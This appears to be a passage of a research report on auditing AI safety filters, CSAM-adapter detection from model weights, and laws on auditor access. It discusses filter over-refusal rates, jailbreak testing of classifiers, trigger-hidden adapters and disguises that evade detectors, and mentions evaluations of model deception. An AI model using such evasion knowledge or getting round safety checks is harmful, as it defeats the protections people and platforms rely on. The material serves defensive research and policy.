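The evidence that it is also the safest is weaker. With only one serious failure, the 95% confidence interval for the new design's failure rate runs from almost zero to about 28 per million attempts, which includes the older design's rate of 19 per million. If the two designs were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The testers' questions and rewards also changed between the experiments.

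Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% reduction. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured the older design again with different settings, it refused 0.073% of traffic, which would make the reduction about 32%.

The 0.05% comes from a "shadow deployment", in which the filter scored a month of real conversations without blocking any of them. This is a good way to estimate wrongful refusals, because users behave normally and the test doesn't deny anyone an answer. The paper defines the figure as the share of all queries that the filter would have refused, although Anthropic calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries. Some of the queries the filter would have refused were presumably harmful, so the rate of wrongful refusals should be slightly lower.

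The new design is also harder for an outsider to examine separately. An auditor can test an ordinary classifier without the chatbot because the classifier takes text as input. The new design's first check takes Claude's activations as input, so an auditor also needs Claude to test it.

### What open-weight classifiers let outsiders check

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of text classifiers that anyone can download, modify and use (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). The user supplies a written policy, and the model reasons about whether a text violates it. An auditor can give the model two versions of a rule and see which texts it classifies differently. They can also run the identity-word test on millions of sentences without paying for each query or asking permission.

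A downloaded version also stays the same, so another researcher can repeat the test years later. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* calls the release a permanent resource that nobody can withdraw. Dai and colleagues monitored hosted systems, which could be changed or withdrawn.

ROOST also values the model's written reasoning as an explanation of its decisions. But OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that are not in the policy. An auditor should therefore treat the reasoning as a clue and test it, for example by removing the phrase the model cites and checking whether the verdict changes.

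The release does not let anyone audit the filters in ChatGPT, because OpenAI uses a different internal model, Safety Reasoner, which it has not released. In a test that required the right answer on several policies at once, Safety Reasoner was correct 52.2% of the time and the larger open model 46.3%. On two public datasets, the models' scores were within about two points of each other. Finding a bias in the open model would give an auditor a reason to look for it in Safety Reasoner, but would not prove it was there.

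Open weights also make fairer comparisons possible. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe texts. For models that write a verdict instead of giving a score, including gpt-oss-safeguard, they calculated a score from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible verdict. A service that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't reveal those probabilities.

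At their normal settings, the researchers' own classifier, Iris, and a general-purpose model from DeepSeek had almost the same F1 score on users' requests (88.8% and 88.5%), but at the 5% limit, Iris caught 78.6% of harmful requests and DeepSeek's model caught 46.6%. Reasoning models tend to give scores very close to 0 or 1, even when they are wrong, so raising the threshold discards many correct flags along with the false ones. None of the other models, including gpt-oss-safeguard, caught more than 66.1% of harmful requests or 65.7% of harmful responses.

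Iris had an advantage because its developers trained it on their own policy and compared the models on their own benchmark. The best reasoning model did slightly better than Iris on average on public benchmarks, from which the developers had removed items whose labels conflicted with their policy. The weights of all these models are public, so other developers can repeat the comparison with a different policy.

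The 5% limit suits teams that review saved conversations, but it is far too loose for a filter that blocks answers automatically. A service with a million harmless requests would block up to 50,000 of them at 5%, compared with about 500 at the 0.05% Anthropic reported. The classifiers could rank quite differently at that lower rate, and measuring this would require many more safe texts.

### Which details could help an attacker

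*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) includes the full lists of permitted and forbidden content but omits other details "to preserve system security". The concern is reasonable for a filter that runs on a company's servers, since anyone who obtained its weights could practise attacks without alerting the company.

Anthropic's public test supports this argument. Anthropic says that participants had two advantages over real attackers: they quickly learned from an automated grader whether an answer counted, and the company left the classifiers unchanged all week. An attacker with a private copy of a filter would have similar advantages and no time limit.

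But some details about a filter would help attackers more than others. As with classifiers for abuse images, error rates are of little use to an attacker, and customers could use a table of wrongful refusals by religion or gender to see which groups the filter would silence. The written policy is also fairly safe to publish, because users can discover most of it by testing the filter. Exact thresholds and examples of harmful content that the filter missed are more sensitive, but a company could show them to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

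Secrecy can also hinder auditors without stopping attackers. Stable Diffusion's safety checker compares each picture with 17 concepts that its developers have not disclosed. Leu and colleagues found that it sometimes flagged photos of sausages and doughnuts, but could only guess which concepts were responsible. The checker was free to download, so an attacker could test any number of pictures in private. Publishing the list of concepts would have added little to that risk and would have let users see what the filter was meant to detect.

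## Testing model adapters from their weights when outputs are illegal

People who customise open image models often share the results online, and some offenders customise them to produce CSAM. A hosting platform in the United States can't test a suspicious upload by generating images with it, because generating CSAM is a crime there whatever the purpose. It usually can't inspect the training images either, since uploaders rarely share them. Two research teams have tried to infer from a model's weights what kind of images its maker trained it on. One team's method detected all 126 CSAM models in its test, but the other team has tested its method only on harmless models.

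### Why prompts and descriptions are not enough

*Position*, by Kale and colleagues, explains what US law allows developers, hotlines and law enforcement to do with CSAM. Developers can compare files with hashes of known CSAM, but they generally can't hold the images or train on them. Hotlines such as NCMEC can hold the images and train on them but can't generate new ones, so they can't test an image generator by prompting it. Only law enforcement can do that, and it may lack the money or technical skill. Developers therefore test with harmless stand-ins, like the child wearing glasses in Creţu's experiments, or avoid such tests altogether.

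The descriptions that accompany uploads are a poor substitute for testing the models. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 63,288 customised image models on a large hosting platform. About 21% came with a detailed record of the training settings, and another 45% came with little more than the base model, the length of training and one trigger word. Uploaders can also falsify these records.

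### What a LoRA adapter contains

Most of these uploads are not complete models. They are adapters, small files of weight changes that a user loads on top of a base model such as Stable Diffusion. The usual technique for making them is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the fine-tuning method in Nief's experiments. A layer of the base model multiplies its input by a large matrix of weights, W. LoRA stores its correction to W as two thin matrices, B and A:

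adapted weights = W + BA.

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million weights. The most common adapter size in the UK survey was rank 16, which means B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so the adapter stores only 32,000 numbers for that layer. A person can train one on a home computer with a few images, and the file is only a few megabytes.

*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 35,000 downloadable model variants that can produce nonconsensual intimate images of real people. Civitai reports that users train hundreds of thousands of new adapters in a single month. Anyone who downloads an adapter and its base model has white-box access to both, so a platform can examine the weights without the maker's cooperation.

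### Measuring how an adapter changes the model

Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, use a method called Gaussian probing. The team came from MIT, Boston University and Thorn. Image models of this type start with random noise and remove it over a series of steps until a picture emerges. The method uses the same process but never produces the picture:

1. Load the adapter and give the model random noise, with no prompt.
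2. Record the activations in chosen layers at each of 30 steps.
3. Average the activations over the steps, and over as many as 1,024 noise samples, to get one list of numbers for the adapter.
4. Train a simple classifier on the lists from adapters whose training content is known.

Each adapter's list is the average of H(j, t), the activations from noise sample j at step t, over all m samples and T steps. Every adapter receives the same kind of noise, so differences between the lists reflect how the adapters change the model's calculations.

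The researchers compared this with a classifier that used the adapter's raw weights, compressed at random to 256 numbers per layer. They tested both on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL 1.0 and FLUX.1-dev, which have from 860 million to 12 billion parameters. For the first experiment, they trained 1,000 adapters on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, with randomly chosen training settings. Both classifiers were almost perfect when the test adapters came from the same datasets as the training ones. When the researchers held back whole datasets for testing, the raw-weight classifier did better on two of the three base models.

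That advantage was partly misleading, because a classifier using raw weights could also distinguish between harmless datasets. It was therefore probably detecting differences between datasets as well as sexual content. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, Gaussian probing separated harmless from sexual datasets but performed close to chance when both datasets were of the same kind.

A second experiment used about 1,000 SDXL adapters from Civitai. The sexual ones tended to have a higher rank and learning rate, which suggests larger weight changes, and a classifier given only the size of the changes did about as well as one given the raw weights. The researchers then rescaled the test adapters to remove this clue and measured the effect by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).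 After rescaling, AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.832 for raw weights and rose slightly, from 0.924 to 0.943, for Gaussian probing.

### What the 100% figure covers

The main test used real CSAM adapters, which authorised organisations held throughout. The researchers do not name these organisations or say where the adapters came from. The comparison set was about 1,000 ordinary and adult adapters from Civitai.

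| | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL 1.0 | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAM adapters | 18 | 34 | 74 |
| CSAM adapters missed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest recall consistent with no misses (95% confidence) | 85% | 92% | 96% |
| Noise samples per adapter | 512 | 512 | 4 |
| Ordinary adapters wrongly flagged as CSAM | Under 1% | Under 1% | 4.2% |

In the MIT News article *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, Zewe reports "100 percent accuracy" in identifying CSAM adapters. This figure is the method's recall, so it doesn't include the ordinary adapters in the table's last row or the roughly 2% to 4% of adult adapters that the method also flagged as CSAM. Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that some of those adult adapters may have been trained on CSAM.

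The recall figure is also less certain than it appears. The lower limits in the table assume that the adapters are independent, but one offender may make several from the same images. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the classifier was trained on only about 13 CSAM adapters in each round of testing.

A more serious problem is that the CSAM adapters and the others came from different sources. If their makers also used different software or versions of the base model, the classifier may have learned some of those differences. The raw-weight classifier did much worse on the CSAM adapters, with an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.87, which is some evidence against an obvious difference of this kind. But that classifier had too few examples for its many inputs, so it could have missed such a difference. The researchers describe the result as evidence that the groups can be separated in these data, not as a claim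 of near-perfect detection in practice.

If one adapter in 1,000 were made for CSAM, a false positive rate of 1% would make about 91% of flags wrong, even with perfect recall. These false flags would be harder to deal with than false flags on images. A reviewer can check a flagged image by looking at it, but checking an adapter that way would require generating an image, which the method is meant to avoid. The platform would have to rely on other clues, such as the uploader's sample images, or remove the adapter without confirmation.

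### Reading the direction of the change

Africa's team at the UK AI Security Institute published a method in July 2026 that doesn't run the model at all. It relies on the fact that an adapter has to do two things to a layer: respond to some cue in the input, and add something to the output. In the simplest case, the adapter's correction to the weights is

ΔW = γwaᵀ, so for an input x it adds ΔWx = γ(a·x)w.

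Here a·x measures how strongly the cue is present, w gives the direction of what the adapter adds, and γ is the adapter's strength. For example, if w = (3, 4), a = (1, 0) and γ = 1, the adapter adds (6, 8) to the output for the input (2, 5) and nothing for the input (0, 5). Whatever it adds lies along (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to a length of one. Increasing γ tenfold would not change that direction.

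Real adapters are more complicated, but singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits any matrix into simple pieces like this one and ranks them by strength. The researchers take the output direction of the strongest piece, called the top left singular vector. They join these directions from 16 layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 into a fingerprint of 12,480 numbers and train an ordinary classifier on the fingerprints. The calculation can run on an ordinary processor.

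The team trained 957 harmless adapters on seven kinds of subject, including 300 on AI-generated faces of children, youths and adults. It did not use any CSAM adapters, so age stood in for the child-related part of CSAM. The table gives AUROC for the fingerprint and for the team's own version of Gaussian probing.

| Task | Fingerprint | Gaussian probing |
|---|---|---|
| Child, youth or adult | 0.993 | 0.967 |
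| Animal genus | 0.987 | 0.860 |
| Seven kinds of subject | 0.976 | 0.986 |

This comparison probably understates how well Gaussian probing works, because the UK team recorded activations from only one part of the model, while Suriyakumar and colleagues got their best results by combining several. Using both methods raised the last score to at least 0.993, so a platform with enough computing power would have reason to run both.

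A classifier with a high AUROC can also make many mistakes. When choosing among the seven subjects, the fingerprint classifier had an accuracy of about 76%, averaged over the subjects. Some of its success came from recognising datasets rather than subjects. A bird detector scored 0.957 when trained on two collections of bird photos, but 0.77 or 0.85 when trained on one and tested on the other. The age test avoids this problem because all the faces came from one dataset, so it also doesn't show whether the detector would work on other pictures of children.

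The age detector did not confidently mistake any of 627 adapters trained on birds, textures and other unrelated subjects for adapters trained on people of a particular age. It was less sensitive to mixtures. For 270 adapters trained on both children and adults, its estimated probability of "child" exceeded 50% only once children made up about 55% of the images. A platform would need a lower threshold to catch adapters trained on a smaller share of children, and would then flag more harmless ones.

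The larger uncertainty is whether detecting age helps to detect CSAM. An adapter trained on family photos should also be classified as "child", so a platform would need to detect sexual content too. In an adapter that had learned both, the strongest direction might reflect only one of them. Africa and colleagues tested one subject per adapter and don't claim that their results apply to CSAM. Suriyakumar's team tested actual CSAM adapters but had very few, while Africa's team tested many adapters but only for a proxy. An authorised organisation could resolve much of this uncertainty by running the UK method on the 126 CSAM adapters.

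### Deliberate disguise

An offender who knows that a platform screens adapters may try to disguise them. The UK fingerprint withstood simple changes to the weights, such as added noise and lower numerical precision, with AUROC never falling below 0.97. The team also trained 60 adapters that revealed what they had learned about age only when a prompt contained a hidden trigger. AUROC dropped to 0.83 overall but was 0.96 for children. (The paper gives chance as 0.33, but for this measure it is 0.5.)

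These results don't cover every disguise. Africa and colleagues found two other techniques that were moderately effective against their method, and withheld the details. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested only rescaling. They ask anyone who finds a weakness to report it to them privately before publishing. Mai and colleagues note that ordinary software security has organisations that coordinate such reports, but this field has none. Anyone can easily rebuild a detector trained only on harmless adapters, which helps small platforms but could let offenders test a disguise in private.

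### "Specialised for" and "capable of"

Suriyakumar and colleagues define the target of Gaussian probing as whether someone trained an adapter directly on images from the harmful category. This is narrower than Zewe's description, which says the method determines whether a model can produce CSAM. An adapter can meet the researchers' definition without having gained any ability to produce harmful images. In their first experiment, some adapters counted as sexual after a single training step. A model can also produce harmful images without having been trained on them, because image models combine concepts they learned separately and users can combine adapters that each look harmless. An adapter that passes the test may therefore still be unsafe, and the method has not been shown to work on base models.

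Specialisation is nevertheless closer than capability to the legal test. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a thing "made or adapted for use for creating" CSAM, punishable by up to five years in prison. According to the government's factsheet, the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for this purpose, not at developers whose models others misuse. Texas bans AI systems developed with the sole intent of producing CSAM. But Mai and colleagues, who include researchers from both adapter studies, say it is unclear how much evidence of specialisation would prove intent. They know of no prosecutions under such laws that could serve as a guide.

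A prosecutor might also want to show that the training set contained a particular abuse image. Membership inference tests are meant to establish this from the model. Mai and colleagues report that these tests are not consistently reliable at the very low false positive rates a court would need, though they work better on small adapters trained on few images. The tests also require the investigator to have the image already. The alternative is to make the model reproduce its training images, but current techniques rely on prompts, and prompting a model to produce CSAM would break US law. Such copies also seem to be uncommon. One study of an image model recovered 109 near-copies from 350,000 of its most duplicated training images.

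### Whether researchers may hold or test these models

It is unclear whether weights could count as illegal images. US Justice Department guidance treats data that can be converted into a visual image as equivalent to the image. A zip file of images clearly fits that description, but a model stores patterns from many images and may not be able to reproduce any of them. If a court decided that weights did count, a researcher could commit an offence by downloading a CSAM adapter to study it. The same definition might raise questions about Gaussian probing, which runs part of the image-generation process but keeps only averaged activations. The UK method avoids that second question because it never runs the model.

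The UK has legislated for authorised testing, but the system is not yet in operation. Home Office minister Hanson introduced the proposal in November 2025 in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025). It covered child sexual abuse imagery, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Technology companies and child-safety charities would be able to check models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records the argument made for the proposal in the House of Lords, that testers could otherwise be prosecuted for images they created during a test.

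The Act became law on 29 April 2026, and only some of its provisions took effect that June, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guide for police forces by the law firm DWF. Section 111, which contains the testing defence, lets the government authorise organisations and set conditions, so the section alone doesn't permit anyone to start testing. In November 2026, Mai and colleagues described the defence as "not yet operational". They found no comparable exemption in US federal or state law.

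In August 2026, the official text still listed the new image-generator offence as not in force. Once it takes effect, people who possess such a model to prevent or investigate crime will have a defence, as will the intelligence agencies and the regulator Ofcom. That defence doesn't cover generating the images, which older laws prohibit.

Hosting platforms will also be exempt from the offence for storing a user's upload if they didn't know what it was and remove it promptly once they find out. The Act doesn't specify whether a classifier's flag counts as knowledge. If it does, platforms that screen uploads will have to act on every flag, including false ones, and could avoid this duty by not screening.

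## What access laws and companies give outside auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues report in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outside evaluators of the most advanced AI systems rarely, if ever, receive the training data or even basic documentation of how a company trained its model. Since then, the European Union has begun to enforce disclosure rules, and Illinois has become the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Neither set of rules gives independent researchers a right to examine a company's datasets or filters.

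### What evaluators receive now

Brundage and colleagues reviewed practice up to December 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, while a few government institutes and non-profits had more. The deepest access that the researchers knew of consisted of testing through an API, some unpublished documents, the model's written reasoning, versions of the model without its usual safety training, one staff interview, and private assurances from the company about specific claims. None of this would let an auditor search a dataset for illegal images or find out which groups a training-data filter removes.

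Companies have given governments, at least, somewhat more access to their safety classifiers than to their training data. Charnock and colleagues' *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic let the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test several versions of their classifiers. The institutes also received classifier scores, details of the safeguards' design and records of known weaknesses. The tests were meant to find ways past the filters. An audit should also check whose harmless requests the filters block, which these tests would not show.

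Evaluators with privileged access mostly study biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, and whether models deceive people. They often have little time. The external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week with each model. Brundage and colleagues add that some companies update a model during an evaluation or, when their servers are overloaded, substitute a weaker version without telling anyone.

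The 2026 documents discussed in earlier sections show no clear improvement. OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5 is less detailed than the one before it, and approved users of the company's CSAM classifier get only black-box access. These documents are weak evidence about private arrangements, because companies usually negotiate evaluators' access in confidential contracts. But in August 2026 the European Commission was still asking leading developers how much access they gave.

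### What the European Union requires

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), providers' main duties are to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training.

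In the Commission's template for this summary, providers list their main sources of data, including the most heavily scraped websites, and describe in general terms how they removed illegal content. If a summary named LAION-5B, readers would know to look up the audits of that dataset. But a summary is unlikely to reveal a fault that nobody has found yet. LAION had described its sources and filters in detail, and Thiel still had to check individual entries to find the illegal images.

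Many developers have published only brief summaries or none at all, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission's AI Office now has the means to pursue them. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists its powers:

- Article 91: demand documents and information
- Article 92: evaluate a model and, if necessary, obtain access to it
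- Article 93: order the company to correct a problem
- Article 101: impose fines

Article 92 is the most important of these for auditors because it lets the Commission appoint independent experts and request source code as well as API access. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

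The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, and contacted developers that had not published a training-data summary. It asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, monitoring after release and the access they give external evaluators. A company that ignores a request receives a second one and can then face a fine.

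These requests are an early step, and the office has few people to examine the answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may be the only people outside management able to say that a published summary is wrong.

A recent amendment to the Act may give regulators more reason to examine image generators. It bans AI systems that generate CSAM or sexually explicit content showing people without their consent, and reportedly takes effect on 2 December 2026.

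External evaluators get their access through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is separate from the Act. Signing is voluntary, but Brundage and colleagues say companies that sign and comply can presume they meet the Act's requirements. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm, must arrange independent evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

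The Code requires "appropriate" access for evaluators. "Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the Code doesn't specify what any of these would involve. Evaluation teams should receive training data, test sets and earlier results, among other things, but only as appropriate for the risk and the method. The guidance on time is more definite. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

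### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to make the Code's requirement more concrete. The table shows what evaluators would receive at each.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Access to the model | Black-box, including versions without safety training | Grey-box, including fine-tuning and output probabilities | White-box |
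| Training data | Topics and sources the company excluded, dual-use topics it included, subjects covered in fine-tuning and safety training | Same as level 1 | Detailed breakdown of the datasets, how the company selected and filtered them |
| Safety mitigations | List of safeguards, design of the filters, performance figures | Same as level 1 | Also filter thresholds, safety datasets and rules for employees' access |
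| Can evaluators switch classifiers off? | Yes | Yes, and they can see the classifiers' responses | Yes, and they can test the classifiers separately from the model |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Level 1 access would let an evaluator switch the classifiers off and measure how much of the protection comes from the filters, and how much harmless text the input filter blocks. An output filter is harder to test this way because it receives only what the model produces. To repeat Leu and colleagues' comparison of photos of women and men, an evaluator would need to submit their own pictures directly to the classifier, which the proposal allows at level 3.

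Access to training data increases much more slowly from level to level. Level 2 adds nothing to level 1, because Charnock and colleagues could find no leading company that had disclosed more. An evaluator at level 2 would know that a company had excluded a dangerous topic but not how much material on it had got past the filter. Even level 3, which includes a breakdown of the datasets, doesn't explicitly let evaluators search them. Charnock and colleagues mention "controlled querying" elsewhere as a form of comprehensive disclosure, and an audit like Thiel's would depend on it.

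Charnock and colleagues believe that the Code requires at least level 1 for the most advanced models and that companies could already offer level 2 without serious security risks. These are their interpretations and have no legal force. They based the levels on publicly known practice, so the state of the art could change if a company has privately given evaluators more access. They designed the levels for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. An auditor studying personal data or the groups that a filter excludes would probably need to search the data earlier than this scheme allows.

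### California and Illinois

California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train the generative AI systems they offer to Californians. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number and types of data points, and when the developer collected them. It must also state whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer cleaned or modified the data and why.

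Someone who trained an image generator on CommonPool could truthfully answer "yes" to the question about personal information. That would help a person decide whether to object, but it would not reveal that the dataset probably contains more than 100,000 résumés of identifiable people. In the description of cleaning, a developer can likewise report that it removed explicit images without saying how many the filter missed or whose harmless photos it discarded.

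Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the act goes significantly further than the comparable laws in California and New York because it requires an independent audit. The requirement applies to developers of the most advanced models with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. These developers must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028.

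The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements for a safety framework, the document explaining how the developer manages catastrophic risks. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it published with redactions. An auditor could therefore judge whether the developer had good reason for the redactions.

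An auditor's access to training data will probably depend on what the company promises in its framework. If the company relies on filtering to keep hazardous biology out of its models, an auditor could reasonably ask for the filter's error rates and a sample of the data. If the framework doesn't mention filtering, the company could argue that the data is irrelevant. The audit will probably not cover bias in a filter or résumés in a dataset, because these would be hard to describe as catastrophic risks.

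Few people will see everything the auditor finds. The public gets a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and both also go to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General, according to the technology vendor Carahsoft. The Act also exempts some related information from freedom-of-information requests, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

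| Rule | What it opens | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| EU training-data summary | General description of sources and processing | The public |
| EU AI Office powers | Documents and, if necessary, the model itself | The Commission and experts it appoints |
| EU Code of Practice | "Appropriate" access to models and information | External evaluators of companies that signed |
| California AB 2013 | High-level summary of training datasets | The public |
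| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Materials reasonably necessary to check compliance with the rules on safety frameworks | An auditor the developer hires; others get a redacted report |

Public disclosure rules cover the most developers but require the least detail. Other rules could give access to the data itself, but only to regulators or to auditors tied to one company. A researcher like Thiel, following up a tip nobody at the company has considered, gets only the public summaries.

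Illinois bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer, but the developer still chooses and hires them. Brundage and colleagues warn that financial auditors who depended on a few large clients for most of their income missed or tolerated disastrous problems at companies such as Enron. The same could happen in AI, where auditors have only a handful of potential clients. Specialised evaluators are also scarce, and the researchers estimate that these organisations employ only a few hundred people full-time.

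### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that serious audits need white-box and outside-the-box access, and complain that companies have lobbied for less. For example, Google told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to its source code, such as checking inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated and point out that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its internal reasoning is still biased. They also want audit reports to disclose what access the auditor had, since a clean result means little without that information.

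Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, put more weight on black-box access, which they argue is the minimum any auditor should have, mainly because it produces evidence about the particular system people will use. An auditor who has only the training data can't be sure how the finished model behaves, because developers can train very different models on the same dataset by changing the architecture, the settings or the learning method.

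Black-box tests also have practical advantages. An auditor can run the same test on several companies' systems, repeat it after an update and simulate situations that have not yet occurred. The company doesn't have to reveal its methods. Cen and Alur compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car, which shows how the whole vehicle performs without the tester having to examine every part.

The LAION-5B audit supports their point about data, because it could not show how much the illegal images affected Stable Diffusion. But some faults in data matter whatever the model does. If a company has copied images of abuse or people's passports, the files are more direct evidence of this than the model's outputs. Black-box access is therefore a sensible minimum for auditing a model's behaviour but a poor one for auditing what a company collected.

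Black-box results reflect how a system behaves in practice only if the auditor tests the system that users get. Cen and Alur write that the results are guaranteed to reflect this behaviour, but companies sometimes switch models without notice. An auditor would need at least a record of which version and which filters were active during each test.

Cen and Alur acknowledge that black-box access is not always sufficient, because it can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice. They describe how Facebook's ranking formula once gave emoji reactions five times the weight of "likes", which unintentionally promoted posts that made people angry. An early audit of the formula might have led the company to reconsider. They therefore disagree with Casper and colleagues mainly about how much more access to require, and when.

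Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a statistical test of a specific claim, which first requires deciding which side has the burden of proof. Suppose a company says its filter blocks at most 1% of harmless requests, and an auditor sends 1,000 of them. If the law presumes the claim is true, the auditor needs at least 16 blocked requests to reject it at the usual 5% significance level. If the company has to prove the claim to the same standard, its filter can block no more than four. With five to 15 blocked requests, the company passes only if the law presumes its claim is true.

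An auditor can use the same approach to show when black-box access is inadequate. If proving that a fault is rare enough would take millions of test images and the budget allows only 10,000, the auditor needs to either make a weaker claim or use other evidence, such as the filter's scores or the training data.

This seems a better basis for regulation than a single level of access for every audit. But companies would have to make claims specific enough to test, and Brundage and colleagues say companies' claims about safeguards are often vague. Casper is an author of all three papers cited here that call for deeper access, so they aren't three independent judgements.

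### What companies fear

Companies worry mainly that deeper access could let competitors learn trade secrets and attackers learn how to defeat safeguards. Charnock and colleagues take both concerns seriously. Researchers have shown that the probabilities a language model assigns to its outputs can reveal details of its size and architecture. An evaluator who works for several companies might carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. Someone who can fine-tune a model and test its classifiers may discover attacks that would be dangerous if leaked.

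Some laws explicitly protect trade secrets. Cen and Alur quote California's consumer privacy law, whose section on risk assessments does not require a business to disclose them. They consider the training procedure, including the goals and settings a developer chose, to be arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI system.

The risk depends on what leaves the company. A copy of the training data could be very valuable to a competitor, and an archive of successful attacks would be useful to a criminal, but neither would benefit from knowing how many images match a list of known CSAM. Auditors often need to search or test secret material but don't need to take it away, so the practical problem is how to give them this access and still trust the results.

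### On-site review and research interfaces

Auditors can review sensitive material on site without any new technology. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. Other industries already use supervised reading rooms, background checks and escorts for similar purposes. The non-profit evaluator METR has reviewed an unredacted safety document and told the public whether the company's redactions were reasonable.

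The main drawback of on-site review is the time it takes from experienced staff, who have to prepare the material and supervise visitors. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may not have enough of these staff. On-site review would suit filter thresholds, test records and written descriptions of data collection. An audit of a large dataset would also need software, because nobody can read billions of captions. The auditors have to trust that the company has shown them everything relevant.

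Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors work on the company's servers. A research interface could extend this access to datasets and filters. The company can give each auditor a temporary account, limit what the account can reach and log every action. Auditors could submit a list of hashes to check against a dataset and get back the number of matches, or find out what share of images from each country a filter removed. They could also run their own test images through a classifier and see the scores.

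This is probably the most useful arrangement for the audits in this report, since most of them depended on running many searches or tests. Companies already provide some of the tools by letting outsiders fine-tune certain models and view some output probabilities through APIs. Access to data would take more work, because a developer would have to keep its datasets searchable and retain records of what it filtered out. Evaluators may also face problems they have had with ordinary APIs, including low query limits and faults that appear only after hours of testing.

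An interface can also leak secrets if it allows too many precise queries. The company could return only totals and refuse searches that match very few items, but that would hide the rare material some auditors are looking for. For CSAM, the company could instead send any matches directly to an organisation that may lawfully handle them.

Companies could avoid some of the security problems by using internal auditors. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe a team that reports directly to the board and has broad access to internal information. They acknowledge that such a team may be less independent than an outside firm, and propose combining an internal head of audit with external specialists. This could help a board learn about a badly filtered dataset, but the public would still have to trust the company to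 disclose what the auditors found.

### Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that runs a program without letting the machine's owner see or change what happens inside. A developer could load a classifier into the enclave, an auditor could load a secret set of test images, and both would receive only the agreed results. The developer would not see the images, so it could not adjust the classifier to pass the test, and the auditor would not obtain the classifier.

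According to Charnock and colleagues, enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and the tools need to become less burdensome before companies can rely on them at scale. Testing a small image classifier in an enclave is likely to be much easier than searching a dataset of billions of images or running one of the largest language models.

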